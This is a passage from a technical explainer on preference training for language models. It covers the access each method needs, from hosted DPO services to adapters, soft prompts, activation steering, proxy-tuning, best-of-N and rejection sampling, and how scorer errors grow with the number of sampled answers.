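2. Gradients through the network, which show how each weight affects those log-probabilities.
3. A place to store the change. Usually the program overwrites the weights, but it can also keep the change in a separate file.
4. A way to run the changed model, both for the next training step and for the people who will use it.

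Outsiders can do more of this than one might expect. The gradient of the DPO loss has two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \underbrace{-\beta w}_{\text{one number}} \; \underbrace{\big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big)}_{\text{one number for every weight}}$$

Anyone who has the log-probabilities of both answers under the policy and the reference model can calculate the factor on the left, which sets how strongly to push the two answers apart. With a beta of 0.1 and a gap of 8 between the log-ratios, w is 0.31 and the factor is −0.031. The factor on the right has one entry per weight, or 7 billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights, and computing them requires the weights and the internal state of every layer.

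Leaving out the reward model removes none of the four requirements, as a comparison of the methods shows.

| Needed for training | PPO | Online DPO | Offline DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model or other judge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Value model | Yes | No | No | No |
| New answers from the policy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Log-probabilities from a reference model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
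| Log-probabilities from the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradients through the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A place to store the change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A way to run the changed policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DPO is less useful than RLHF to someone without write access. A customer of a closed model can collect its answers, pay people to compare them and train a reward model on the comparisons. The customer cannot then train the closed model against that reward model, but can still use the reward model to pick the best of several answers. DPO merges these two stages into one that trains the policy itself, so the customer cannot run it on the closed model at all.

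### Fixed weights, fixed probabilities

A language model's weights, its input, and the sampling rule, which includes the temperature, determine how likely it is to give each possible answer. If all three stay the same, so do these probabilities, though individual answers still vary because the program draws tokens at random.

The DPO loss is a function of the weights. Calculating it yields a number, such as 0.693, and leaves the model as it was. Training lowers the loss through the update that follows the calculation,

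$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

where η is the learning rate. Without permission to carry out this update, a customer can measure the loss every day for a year and get 0.693 each time.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A customer who knows the rewards can calculate the best policy exactly, with probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, but the model will still give answer A half the time. The customer can change how often users see each answer only by changing the weights, the input, or the way a program samples and selects answers. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101* (2026) similarly distinguishes fine-tuning, which changes a model's learned parameters, from adding instructions to each request.

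Closed models sometimes seem to change without anyone training them. A chatbot may remember that a user likes short answers, but it usually does this by saving a note and adding it to later prompts, which changes the input, not the weights. A model's behaviour may also shift overnight because the provider has replaced its weights with those of a newer version under the same name.

So a preference loss can improve only something that is adjustable and affects the probabilities of answers. In DPO as Rafailov and colleagues described it, this is the model's weights. Several techniques adjust other things, which means the claim that preference training needs write access to the weights is not always literally true.

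### Adapters

LoRA trains a model without altering its original weights. Much of a language model consists of large matrices, and LoRA adds the product of two much smaller ones to some of them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. Training changes only A and B, which developers save in a small file called an adapter.

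This suits DPO well. B starts as all zeros, so the policy is identical to the original model when training begins. Switching the adapter off later restores the original model, which can serve as the reference model without a second copy in memory.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but the four requirements remain. To compute the gradient for an adapter in an early layer, the program has to work backwards through all the frozen layers after it. Someone also has to insert the adapter into the running model. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* (2026) describes an adapter as a set of learned weight updates that cannot run by itself. Microsoft's service lets a customer attach separate adapters for customer support and finance to a single shared copy of a Qwen model. It also checks each adapter for compatibility, since a base model with the right name may still be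 the wrong version.

A developer can also add BA to W permanently and discard the adapter, which leaves an ordinary model with changed weights. LoRA makes write access cheaper and easier to share among customers, but the provider of a closed model still has to grant it.

### Soft prompts and searches over text

Soft prompts come closer to a real exception. Before a language model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of several thousand numbers. A soft prompt is a series of such lists that don't correspond to any token, placed in front of the user's text. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer can use the DPO loss to train a soft prompt of 20 lists with 4,096 numbers each, or 81,920 numbers in total.

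In practice, training a soft prompt requires nearly the same access as training an adapter, even though a soft prompt changes the input rather than the weights. Training it requires gradients through the network, and using it requires a way to insert lists of numbers after the step that converts tokens into numbers. An ordinary interface accepts only text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, text can produce only 50,000 different lists at each position, and a trained soft prompt will almost never match them.

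An ordinary text prompt needs no such entrance, and here the claim about write access does reach a limit. Suppose that an interface returns the log-probabilities of answers that a customer supplies. The customer can treat the model with an added instruction as the policy, and the same model without it as the reference model. With a beta of 0.1, one instruction might have this effect on a pair:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Log-ratio |
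|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −40 | −36 | 4 |
| Rejected answer | −41 | −43 | −2 |

A gap of 6 gives a margin of 0.6, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.437. The customer can try a hundred instructions on the whole dataset and keep the one with the lowest loss. This method uses preference pairs and the DPO loss but needs no reward model or write access.

The search improves the instruction but doesn't change the model, so the customer has to send the instruction with every request. It can also only change behaviour in ways that some piece of text can bring about, and the result may fall well short of the best policy. Write access is therefore necessary for training a model on preferences, but not for using preferences to choose the model's input.

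### Training without gradients

Gradient-free optimisation dispenses with the backward pass. In its simplest form, the program picks a random direction z, which contains one random number for each weight. It moves the weights a tiny distance ε in that direction and measures the loss, then does the same in the opposite direction. The difference gives an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + \varepsilon z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \varepsilon z)}{2\varepsilon}\, z$$

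If ε is 0.001 and the two losses are 0.690 and 0.696, the fraction is −3. The loss falls in the direction of z, so the program moves the weights that way. Each step needs only two forward passes, which saves the memory a backward pass would use. Progress is slow, because a single random direction gives very little information about billions of weights.

A provider could allow this kind of training without revealing any gradients, but the weights have to change twice to measure the two losses and again for the update. The zeroth-order method by Chen and colleagues, which tries small random changes to the output layer, also requires changing the weights. Gradient-free training therefore removes one of the four requirements but makes heavier use of the others.

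### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. To make an assistant friendlier, a developer runs friendly and curt answers through the model and records the hidden embeddings at some layer. The average for the friendly answers minus the average for the curt ones is the steering vector. As the model generates text, the program adds a multiple of this vector to that layer's output. Preference pairs can supply the two sets of answers, and the method needs no loss or gradient.

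No file of weights changes, but the effect is the same as if one had. If the layer computes Wx + b, then

$$(Wx + b) + \alpha v = Wx + (b + \alpha v)$$

so adding the vector at every position is equivalent to editing the layer's bias b, which is one of the model's parameters. Where a layer has no bias, the vector supplies one. Whoever can insert a steering vector can thus make at least one kind of change to the model's parameters, and customers of a closed model normally cannot.

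All of these techniques except the search over text prompts require someone to add or change numbers inside the running model. Preference training needs write access in this sense, which is broader than permission to overwrite the original weights.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | What the user receives | What the user can do with preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sampled answers | Train a reward model or a different language model; compare prompts by their results; choose among answers |
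| Token probabilities | Answers with the probabilities of some or all tokens | Also calculate losses, if the interface scores supplied text |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The name of a changed model that the provider runs | Train with the losses and settings that the provider offers |
| Programmable hosted training | Remote commands for computing gradients and updating the model | Train with a loss of their own |
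| Full weights | The file itself | Use any of the methods, including steering and soft prompts |

The levels of access aren't strictly ordered. A customer using hosted fine-tuning can run DPO without seeing any log-probabilities, because the provider computes them. A customer with token probabilities sees more of the model but can't train it. They can still combine those probabilities with the outputs of small models they have trained themselves, which is called proxy-tuning. Even a customer who gets only text can train a small advisor model to write hints into the closed model's prompt.

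Read access to a model's weights is also hard to separate from write access. Anyone who can copy the weights can change the copy, limited only by a licence or the cost of hardware. A provider that wants to let others train its model but keep the weights secret has to run the training itself.

### DPO as a service at OpenAI

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider changes the weights on the customer's behalf. The customer decides what the change should achieve, and the provider makes it, stores it and runs the resulting model. For DPO, OpenAI asks customers to upload a file in which each line contains an input, a preferred output and a non-preferred output. The service accepts only single-turn text conversations that end with the two competing answers.

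Customers can set beta to any value from 0 to 2 or let OpenAI choose. In its guide, OpenAI suggests starting at about 1. By the earlier calculation, the weight on a pair at that beta drops to 0.12 once training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer by 7.4. The same drop takes a factor of 2.7 at a beta of 2 and 485 million at a beta of 0.1, so OpenAI's suggestion is cautious.

The guide's example nevertheless uses a beta of 0.1. It trains GPT-4.1 mini to adopt the invented firm's style, using 500 preference pairs written by the same model. GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to write the preferred answers as an outrageously friendly support agent and the rejected ones tersely and without empathy. The job makes two passes over 400 of the pairs in batches of 8, for 100 gradient steps. Before training, GPT-4.1 gave the model's answers an average of 2.5 out of 4 for enthusiasm.

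For real use, OpenAI recommends thousands to tens of thousands of pairs. The example also risks the kind of overshooting that Geng and colleagues saw with headings, because every pair favours the more exuberant answer. The judge's instructions reserve the top score for multiple emojis, exclamations or upbeat phrases, so a model that overshot would get full marks.

Delegation limits what customers can do about such problems. They cannot replace the DPO loss with IPO or SimPO, or compute the CHES score to find troublesome pairs, since that score requires the model's hidden embeddings. They can follow OpenAI's advice to run supervised fine-tuning on some of the preferred answers first, and sample answers from the finished model and read them.

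The provider also decides whether anyone may run the changed model. After each training job, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories, including threats, propaganda, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in one category fail, the company blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. These tests can catch accidents as well as abuse. For example, they can catch the kind of accident Razin and colleagues reported, in which training on preference pairs meant to increase a model's refusals reduced them.

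### How OpenAI is closing the service

A provider that grants write access can also withdraw it. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would wind down fine-tuning in stages:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never used fine-tuning can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
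| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new models |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all their fine-tuned versions shut down |

A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on 5 January can use it for nine days. GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions already had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for GPT-4.1, but customers cannot transfer their training to it because the changes apply only to GPT-4.1's weights.

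Customers do keep their preference pairs and can use them to train a different model. But the experiments by Xu and colleagues showed that the data has to suit the model, and answers written by GPT-4.1 may be unlike those the next model would write.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and offers its own service for training them. In February, Microsoft (2026) published a guide to DPO on this service, which uses the same data format as OpenAI's. Microsoft's documentation from spring 2026 listed DPO for GPT-4o and the three sizes of GPT-4.1, only supervised fine-tuning for the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, and only reinforcement learning for the reasoning model o4-mini. Training on Microsoft's shared capacity started at $1.70 per million tokens.

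Microsoft has also set later closing dates than OpenAI for the same model.

| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Last date for training new versions | 6 January 2027 | No earlier than 14 April 2027 |
| Fine-tuned versions shut down | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

The two companies hold the same weights, but each decides who can change its copy and for how long. That is why customers of one will be able to train the model for at least three months longer than customers of the other.

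In 2025, Google also began offering preference tuning for its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Amazon began offering DPO for its closed Nova models.

### Hosts that let customers write the loss

The choice is much wider for open-weight models. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises training for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The company offers ready-made DPO jobs, much like OpenAI's, and a separate service for customers who want to write their own training loop.

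Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker, a service that comes close to selling the parts of a training step separately. The customer's program runs on their own computer and sends four commands to Tinker's machines. These commands sample tokens, run a forward and a backward pass to compute gradients, update the weights, and save the result. The customer supplies the data and the loss, so they can use IPO instead of DPO if they prefer. Tinker began in 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, with sizes from 4 billion to 1 trillion weights.

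Microsoft also announced a public preview of Programmed Training on 24 November (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). Customers write the training loop, and Microsoft supplies the processors.

The provider of a closed model could offer Tinker's four commands without releasing its weights. It would have to trust customers to choose their own loss, or test every resulting model as OpenAI does. The developer of an open-weight model has already given up control over how others train it, and a host has no secret weights to protect.

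### Switching to an open-weight model

A customer who wants to train on preferences but cannot get write access to a closed model can use an open-weight one, though it will be a weaker starting point. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap in time, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted the days since its release. The results on 3 December 2026 were as follows.

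| Model | Score | First closed model at that level | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed model) | 368 | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and this lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. A three-month lag is fairly typical of recent years. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The comparison leaves out unreleased models that closed developers use internally.

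Other measurements put the gap higher. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average of four months for January to May 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training data, which would make open-weight models look better than they are. If that pattern still holds, three months understates the gap on unpublished tasks.

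For preference training, open-weight models should be compared with the closed models that customers can train, because the provider of the newest closed model may not let anyone train it. The GPT-4.1 models that OpenAI and Microsoft customers can train with DPO date from April 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matches the general ability of a closed model from September 2026, so switching to it from OpenAI's DPO service gains well over a year of progress in general ability.

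Size is a more serious obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even training a small adapter requires enough memory to hold all of them, which is 6 terabytes at two bytes each. Training all the weights in the usual way takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 48 terabytes, including gradients and running averages. The largest model on Tinker in October had a third as many weights. Many customers will therefore train a model smaller than the best open-weight one and be more than three months behind.

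Whether they lose anything depends on the task. Thinking Machines Lab reports that some of its customers trained models that beat the leading closed models at specialised work such as financial judgement and hardware design. The company sells the training service and picked the examples, but the claim is plausible for narrow tasks with good training data. DPO is unlikely to make up for a weaker model on broad, difficult work. Even the best dataset that Ivison and colleagues tried raised Tülu 2's average score by only about 4 points.

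OpenAI closing its service doesn't affect an open-weight model that the customer has stored, but no one else will test that model in 13 safety categories before it goes into use. Preference training can easily reduce refusals by accident, so customers who train their own models need to run a similar test themselves.

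## Steering a frozen model through its token probabilities or by choosing among its answers

DPO stores a preference in a model's weights, but the formula behind it can also be used to apply a preference while a frozen model writes. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled. A separate program can do this calculation if it can read the frozen model's token probabilities. If the interface returns only text, the program can request several answers and pass on the best one.

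### Adding a small model's training to a large one

A DPO-trained model and its reference model together give any answer an implicit reward. Both of those models can be small, and their implicit reward can then guide a third, much larger model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this emulated fine-tuning. If $\pi_L$ is the frozen large model, $\pi_S$ a small model and $\pi_S^{+}$ the small model after training, the probability of the next token becomes

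$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\; \pi_L(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \frac{\pi_S^{+}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

For each token, the program subtracts the untrained small model's log-probability from the trained small model's and adds the difference to the large model's log-probability. The normalising constant $Z_t$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and the answer so far is "He was born in". The right answer is Paris. The calculation below uses invented probabilities for three possible next tokens.

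| Next token | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Difference in log-probability | Large model | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Beijing | 0.30 | 0.57 | +0.64 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.38 | +0.64 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Training made the small model answer with a place instead of a year, but it still ranks Beijing above Paris. The large model gives Paris three times the probability of Beijing, but gives the year twice the probability of Paris. The combination gives Paris a probability of 70%, although neither the trained small model nor the large one ranks it first.

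The fourth column is the small model's implicit reward divided by beta. Adding it to the large model's log-probabilities therefore gives the best policy for that reward, with the large model as the reference. A developer can run DPO on the small model alone, without computing gradients for the large one. The small model can also be fine-tuned by other methods, because every fine-tuned model is the best policy for some reward.

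For answers of more than one token, the formula is an approximation. The best policy divides the products for all answers by a single number, whereas emulated fine-tuning divides at each position by a $Z_t$ that depends on the text so far. Suppose answers have two tokens, and the second-position $Z_t$ is 0.5 after first token A and 1 after first token B. The best policy would then give A, relative to B, half the weight that emulated fine-tuning gives it, because A's continuations earn less reward. Emulated fine-tuning doesn't account for this difference because it chooses the first token without looking ahead.

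Each token requires one pass through the large model and two through small ones. With a 70-billion-weight model and two 7-billion-weight models, this takes about 20% more computation than running the large model alone. Mitchell and colleagues had the trained small model draft several tokens at a time for the three models combined to check, which made generation nearly 2.5 times as fast without changing the results.

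The tests covered the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, and GPT-4 judged responses to 256 everyday prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum. Combining a small model's fine-tuning with a large base model gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that came from fine-tuning a large model instead of a small one. Helpfulness improved less, and depended more on the size of the fine-tuned model.

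A separate reward model can also guide a frozen model token by token. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several such methods, including ARGS. But an ordinary reward model has to score each candidate token separately, while each small language model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass.

### How much proxy-tuning recovers

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls the same formula proxy-tuning and measures it on standard tests. The small pair was the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, and the frozen model was the base version of Llama 2 70B. Meta had trained the chat versions with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the chat version of Llama 2 70B shows what training the large model directly achieves.

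| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM, school mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open questions | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

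Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models on average. The gap is wide largely because a base model can hardly follow instructions, and by the same calculation the 7-billion-weight chat model alone would close about 76% of it. Adding the large model gained 5.5 points on AlpacaFarm and 9 on GSM (the difference between the second and fourth columns). On GSM, direct training still scored almost 20 points higher than proxy-tuning.

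A small model trained for the task helps more. After fine-tuning on GSM's own training problems, the 7-billion-weight model scored 40.6 and raised the frozen 70-billion-weight model's score to 53.9. Fine-tuning the large model directly gave 67.9. For programming, the benefit sometimes disappeared. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, a 7-billion-weight model specialised in Python solved 53.6% within ten attempts, but its combination with the 70-billion-weight base model solved only 50.6%. It therefore makes sense to check that the combination beats the small model alone before using proxy-tuning.

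### Changing beta after training

A developer can multiply the small models' difference by a factor α before adding it. Doubling the difference has the same effect as halving beta. On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues found that answers became steadily more truthful as α rose from 0.2 to 2, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest that stronger tuning makes the model decline more questions.

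The same arithmetic works with two versions of one model, before and after DPO. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary DPO with DeRa, which mixes the two versions' scores while generating text. The table shows the results when DeRa doubled the effect of training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted: DPO | DeRa | Arena-Hard: DPO | DeRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
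| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |

The gains for the two larger models suggest that their DPO runs had used too large a beta or stopped too early. The results for the smaller models are harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues give the two models identical AlpacaEval figures under DeRa, both before and after the length adjustment, which may be a copying error. Mixing roughly doubles generation time and memory. It lets a developer try many strengths after one training run, but that run still requires write access to the weights.

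### Models with different vocabularies

Proxy-tuning adds scores token by token, so all the models have to use the same vocabulary. If one model has a single token for "hypothesis" and another splits the word in two, the models have no matching scores to add. A customer could not directly apply the formula to steer one developer's model with another developer's small model if their vocabularies differed.

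In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove this obstacle by making every model predict the next byte. An English letter is one byte and a Chinese character is usually three. The 256 possible bytes are the same for every model.

To predict the next byte, the program lists the valid token sequences that cover the text so far, allowing the last token to extend past its end. Suppose the text ends in "hypot" and the possible last tokens are "hypothesis" with a probability of 0.06, "hypothetical" with 0.02 and "hypotenuse" with 0.02. The first two continue with an "h" and the third with an "e". Adding the probabilities for each letter and rescaling gives "h" a probability of 80% and "e" 20%. Using the model to predict the next token directly from the fragment would not work as well, because models are rarely trained on words split at unusual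 points. For example, OLMo 2 1B gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", but gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello".

This method was used to steer the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with OLMo 2 1B, which has a different developer and vocabulary.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Llama steered by the OLMo 2 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
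| MMLU | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

The combination beat both models by more than 20 points on each test. Part of the gain on MMLU probably comes from format. Its questions have four options, so the base model's 27.8% is close to guessing, and the small model may mainly have guided how it reasoned and stated an answer. The method works only with vocabularies built with byte-pair encoding, the most common technique. It also generates text more slowly because it chooses each byte separately, and English text averages about 4.5 characters per token.

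### Which interfaces still return probabilities

Liu and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, a closed model. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer, so the team could steer only the first token. They tested the method on 3,531 multiple-choice questions about news too recent to be in GPT-3.5's training data. Further training on articles retrieved for these questions raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. The team then took the difference between the trained and original Llama models' scores for the four options and added it to GPT-3.5's scores, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

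The gain shows that a weak model can improve a stronger one through the stronger model's token probabilities, but it was a gain in knowledge of the news and provides little evidence about preferences. A preference about tone or helpfulness affects many tokens in an answer, while the interface gave access to only one token.

Since then, the leading providers have mostly stopped returning log-probabilities for their newest models.

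| Model | Log-probabilities through the provider's interface |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Gemini 3 models | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that several GPT-5 models returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but often gave a server error when users made permitted requests for two or more alternatives.

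Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models. The interface ignores the log-probabilities setting and always leaves that part of the response empty.

Google introduced token log probabilities (logprobs) for Gemini in July 2025, as Dong announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025). About a year later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the newer models no longer returned them, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the change was intentional for all 3.X models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon after that exchange, on 13 October 2026, so we can't tell from the reply whether the newest Gemini returns logprobs.

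Proxy-tuning also requires the frozen model to continue from each token that the combination picks. Since Gemini 3.6, Google's interface has rejected requests that end with a partly written answer, so access to token probabilities alone would not be enough for proxy-tuning there.

Proxy-tuning is therefore of little use with the best closed models. It remains useful to people who can run an open-weight model, and could in principle change its weights, but lack the hardware to train it, because it needs no memory for the large model's gradients.

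### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling works with any interface that returns text. The program requests N answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Xiao and Zhu trace the idea to machine translation, where developers have long ranked several candidate translations instead of training a better model. According to *AdaBoN*, a 2025 paper on an adaptive version, researchers have used best-of-N as a baseline for aligning language models since 2021.

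In the three-answer example, the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With four draws, the program returns C if it appears at least once, which has probability $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$. It returns A only if all four draws are A, which happens 6% of the time, and B in the remaining 35%. Best-of-4 thus raises the average reward from 0.70 to 1.53 without training the model, close to the 1.55 achieved by the best possible policy at the same KL divergence from the reference model, 0.56.

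The same closeness appears outside the example. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest increase in reward that any policy can achieve at a given beta. It equals beta times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the KL divergence from the best policy to the reference model plus the divergence in the opposite direction. In the example, at a beta of 1, the two divergences are 0.32 and 0.33, and their sum of 0.65 equals the best policy's increase in reward from 0.70 to 1.35. In the paper's comparison of PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N against this limit, best-of-N matched it closely.

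The comparison measures reward and divergence but not the compute needed to generate answers. Best-of-16 generates 16 answers for every prompt, whereas a DPO-trained model generates one. The interface Anthropic describes returns one answer per request, so best-of-16 takes 16 requests. It also does not allow a temperature above 1, which limits how varied the answers can be. If the answers are nearly the same, the scorer has little to choose between.

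Some methods reduce the waste by abandoning weak answers before they are finished. Pan and colleagues describe TreeBoN, which scores partial answers, drops the weak ones and generates several continuations of the strong ones. Like proxy-tuning, it needs a model that can continue from a partial answer.

Choosing among N answers can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as before, however good the scorer is. DPO has no such limit, and with a small beta it can make a good answer thousands of times as likely.

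### Sampling exactly from the best policy

Best-of-N only approximates the best policy for a given beta. Rejection sampling can reproduce it exactly, using only draws from the frozen model and their rewards. The program draws one answer at a time and keeps it with a probability of

$$e^{(r(x,y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward that any answer can get. If it rejects the answer, it draws another. At a beta of 1, the example works out as follows.

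| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Chance of keeping it | Share of all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.110 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.378 |

The program keeps 37.8% of draws, so it needs about 2.6 draws for each answer it returns. Among the answers it keeps, the shares of A, B and C are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, which are exactly the best policy's probabilities. The program never computes the normaliser Z because it only compares each answer's reward with the maximum.

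A smaller beta makes the program reject more answers. At a beta of 0.5, it draws about 4 answers for each one it keeps. As beta approaches zero, it keeps only answer C, and the average approaches 5 draws, which is 1 divided by C's probability of 0.2.

Because of that limit, rare answers take many draws to find. If the frozen model writes the best kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, a strict program needs up to 10,000 draws to return one, or 4 million tokens at 400 tokens per draw. Best-of-N with 16 draws would include such an answer only 0.16% of the time. Training can raise the probability of a rare answer once, after which each use needs only one draw. Selection from outside works best for behaviour that the frozen model already shows fairly often.

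A second drawback of rejection sampling is that it requires knowing the highest possible reward, which explains why developers usually prefer best-of-N. If the program in the example uses a maximum of 3 instead of 2, the result is still correct, but the program keeps fewer draws. It then needs about 7 draws per answer at a beta of 1, and about 110,000 at a beta of 0.1. If the maximum is set too low, the program keeps all answers with rewards above it at the same rate and no longer reproduces the best policy.

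In work on language models, "rejection sampling" can also mean fine-tuning a model on the best of its sampled answers, which is how Xiao and Zhu use the term. This requires write access to the weights.

### The scorer and its mistakes

Both selection methods need a score for every answer, so they need something to do the job of the reward model that DPO removed. As in online DPO, this scorer can be a program that checks answers, a trained reward model or a general language model.

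A customer can also train a small open-weight model with DPO and use its implicit reward to score a closed model's answers and choose among them. The implicit reward is computed from finished text by the small model and its reference model, so their vocabulary doesn't have to match the closed model's, and the closed model's interface doesn't have to return probabilities. However, the scores are sensitive to changes in wording, as the implicit reward is in general.

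Any learned scorer makes mistakes, and drawing more answers gives it more chances to make them. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are good, and one in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than any good answer, perhaps because it is long and confidently worded. The scorer ranks all the others correctly.

| Number of answers, N | Chance that the chosen answer is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 16 | 96% |
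| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The average score rises throughout the table, so anyone judging by score alone would choose the largest N. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern in a real test on GSM8K, using three language models and a learned reward model. The average score kept rising with N, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The paper proposes a rule for choosing N that accounts for uncertainty when comparing values of N and guards against moving too far from the original model.

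Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this weakness is general. With an imperfect reward model, best-of-N can perform as well as possible if N is well chosen and the frozen model covers good answers very thoroughly. With a large N, it selects answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. Under more realistic assumptions about coverage, they could not prove an equally strong guarantee for best-of-N, even with the right N.

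Combining several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a good combination provably reduces the problem, but the problem persists when the models share errors. Reward models trained on the same preference pairs may well share errors, for instance by all favouring long answers.

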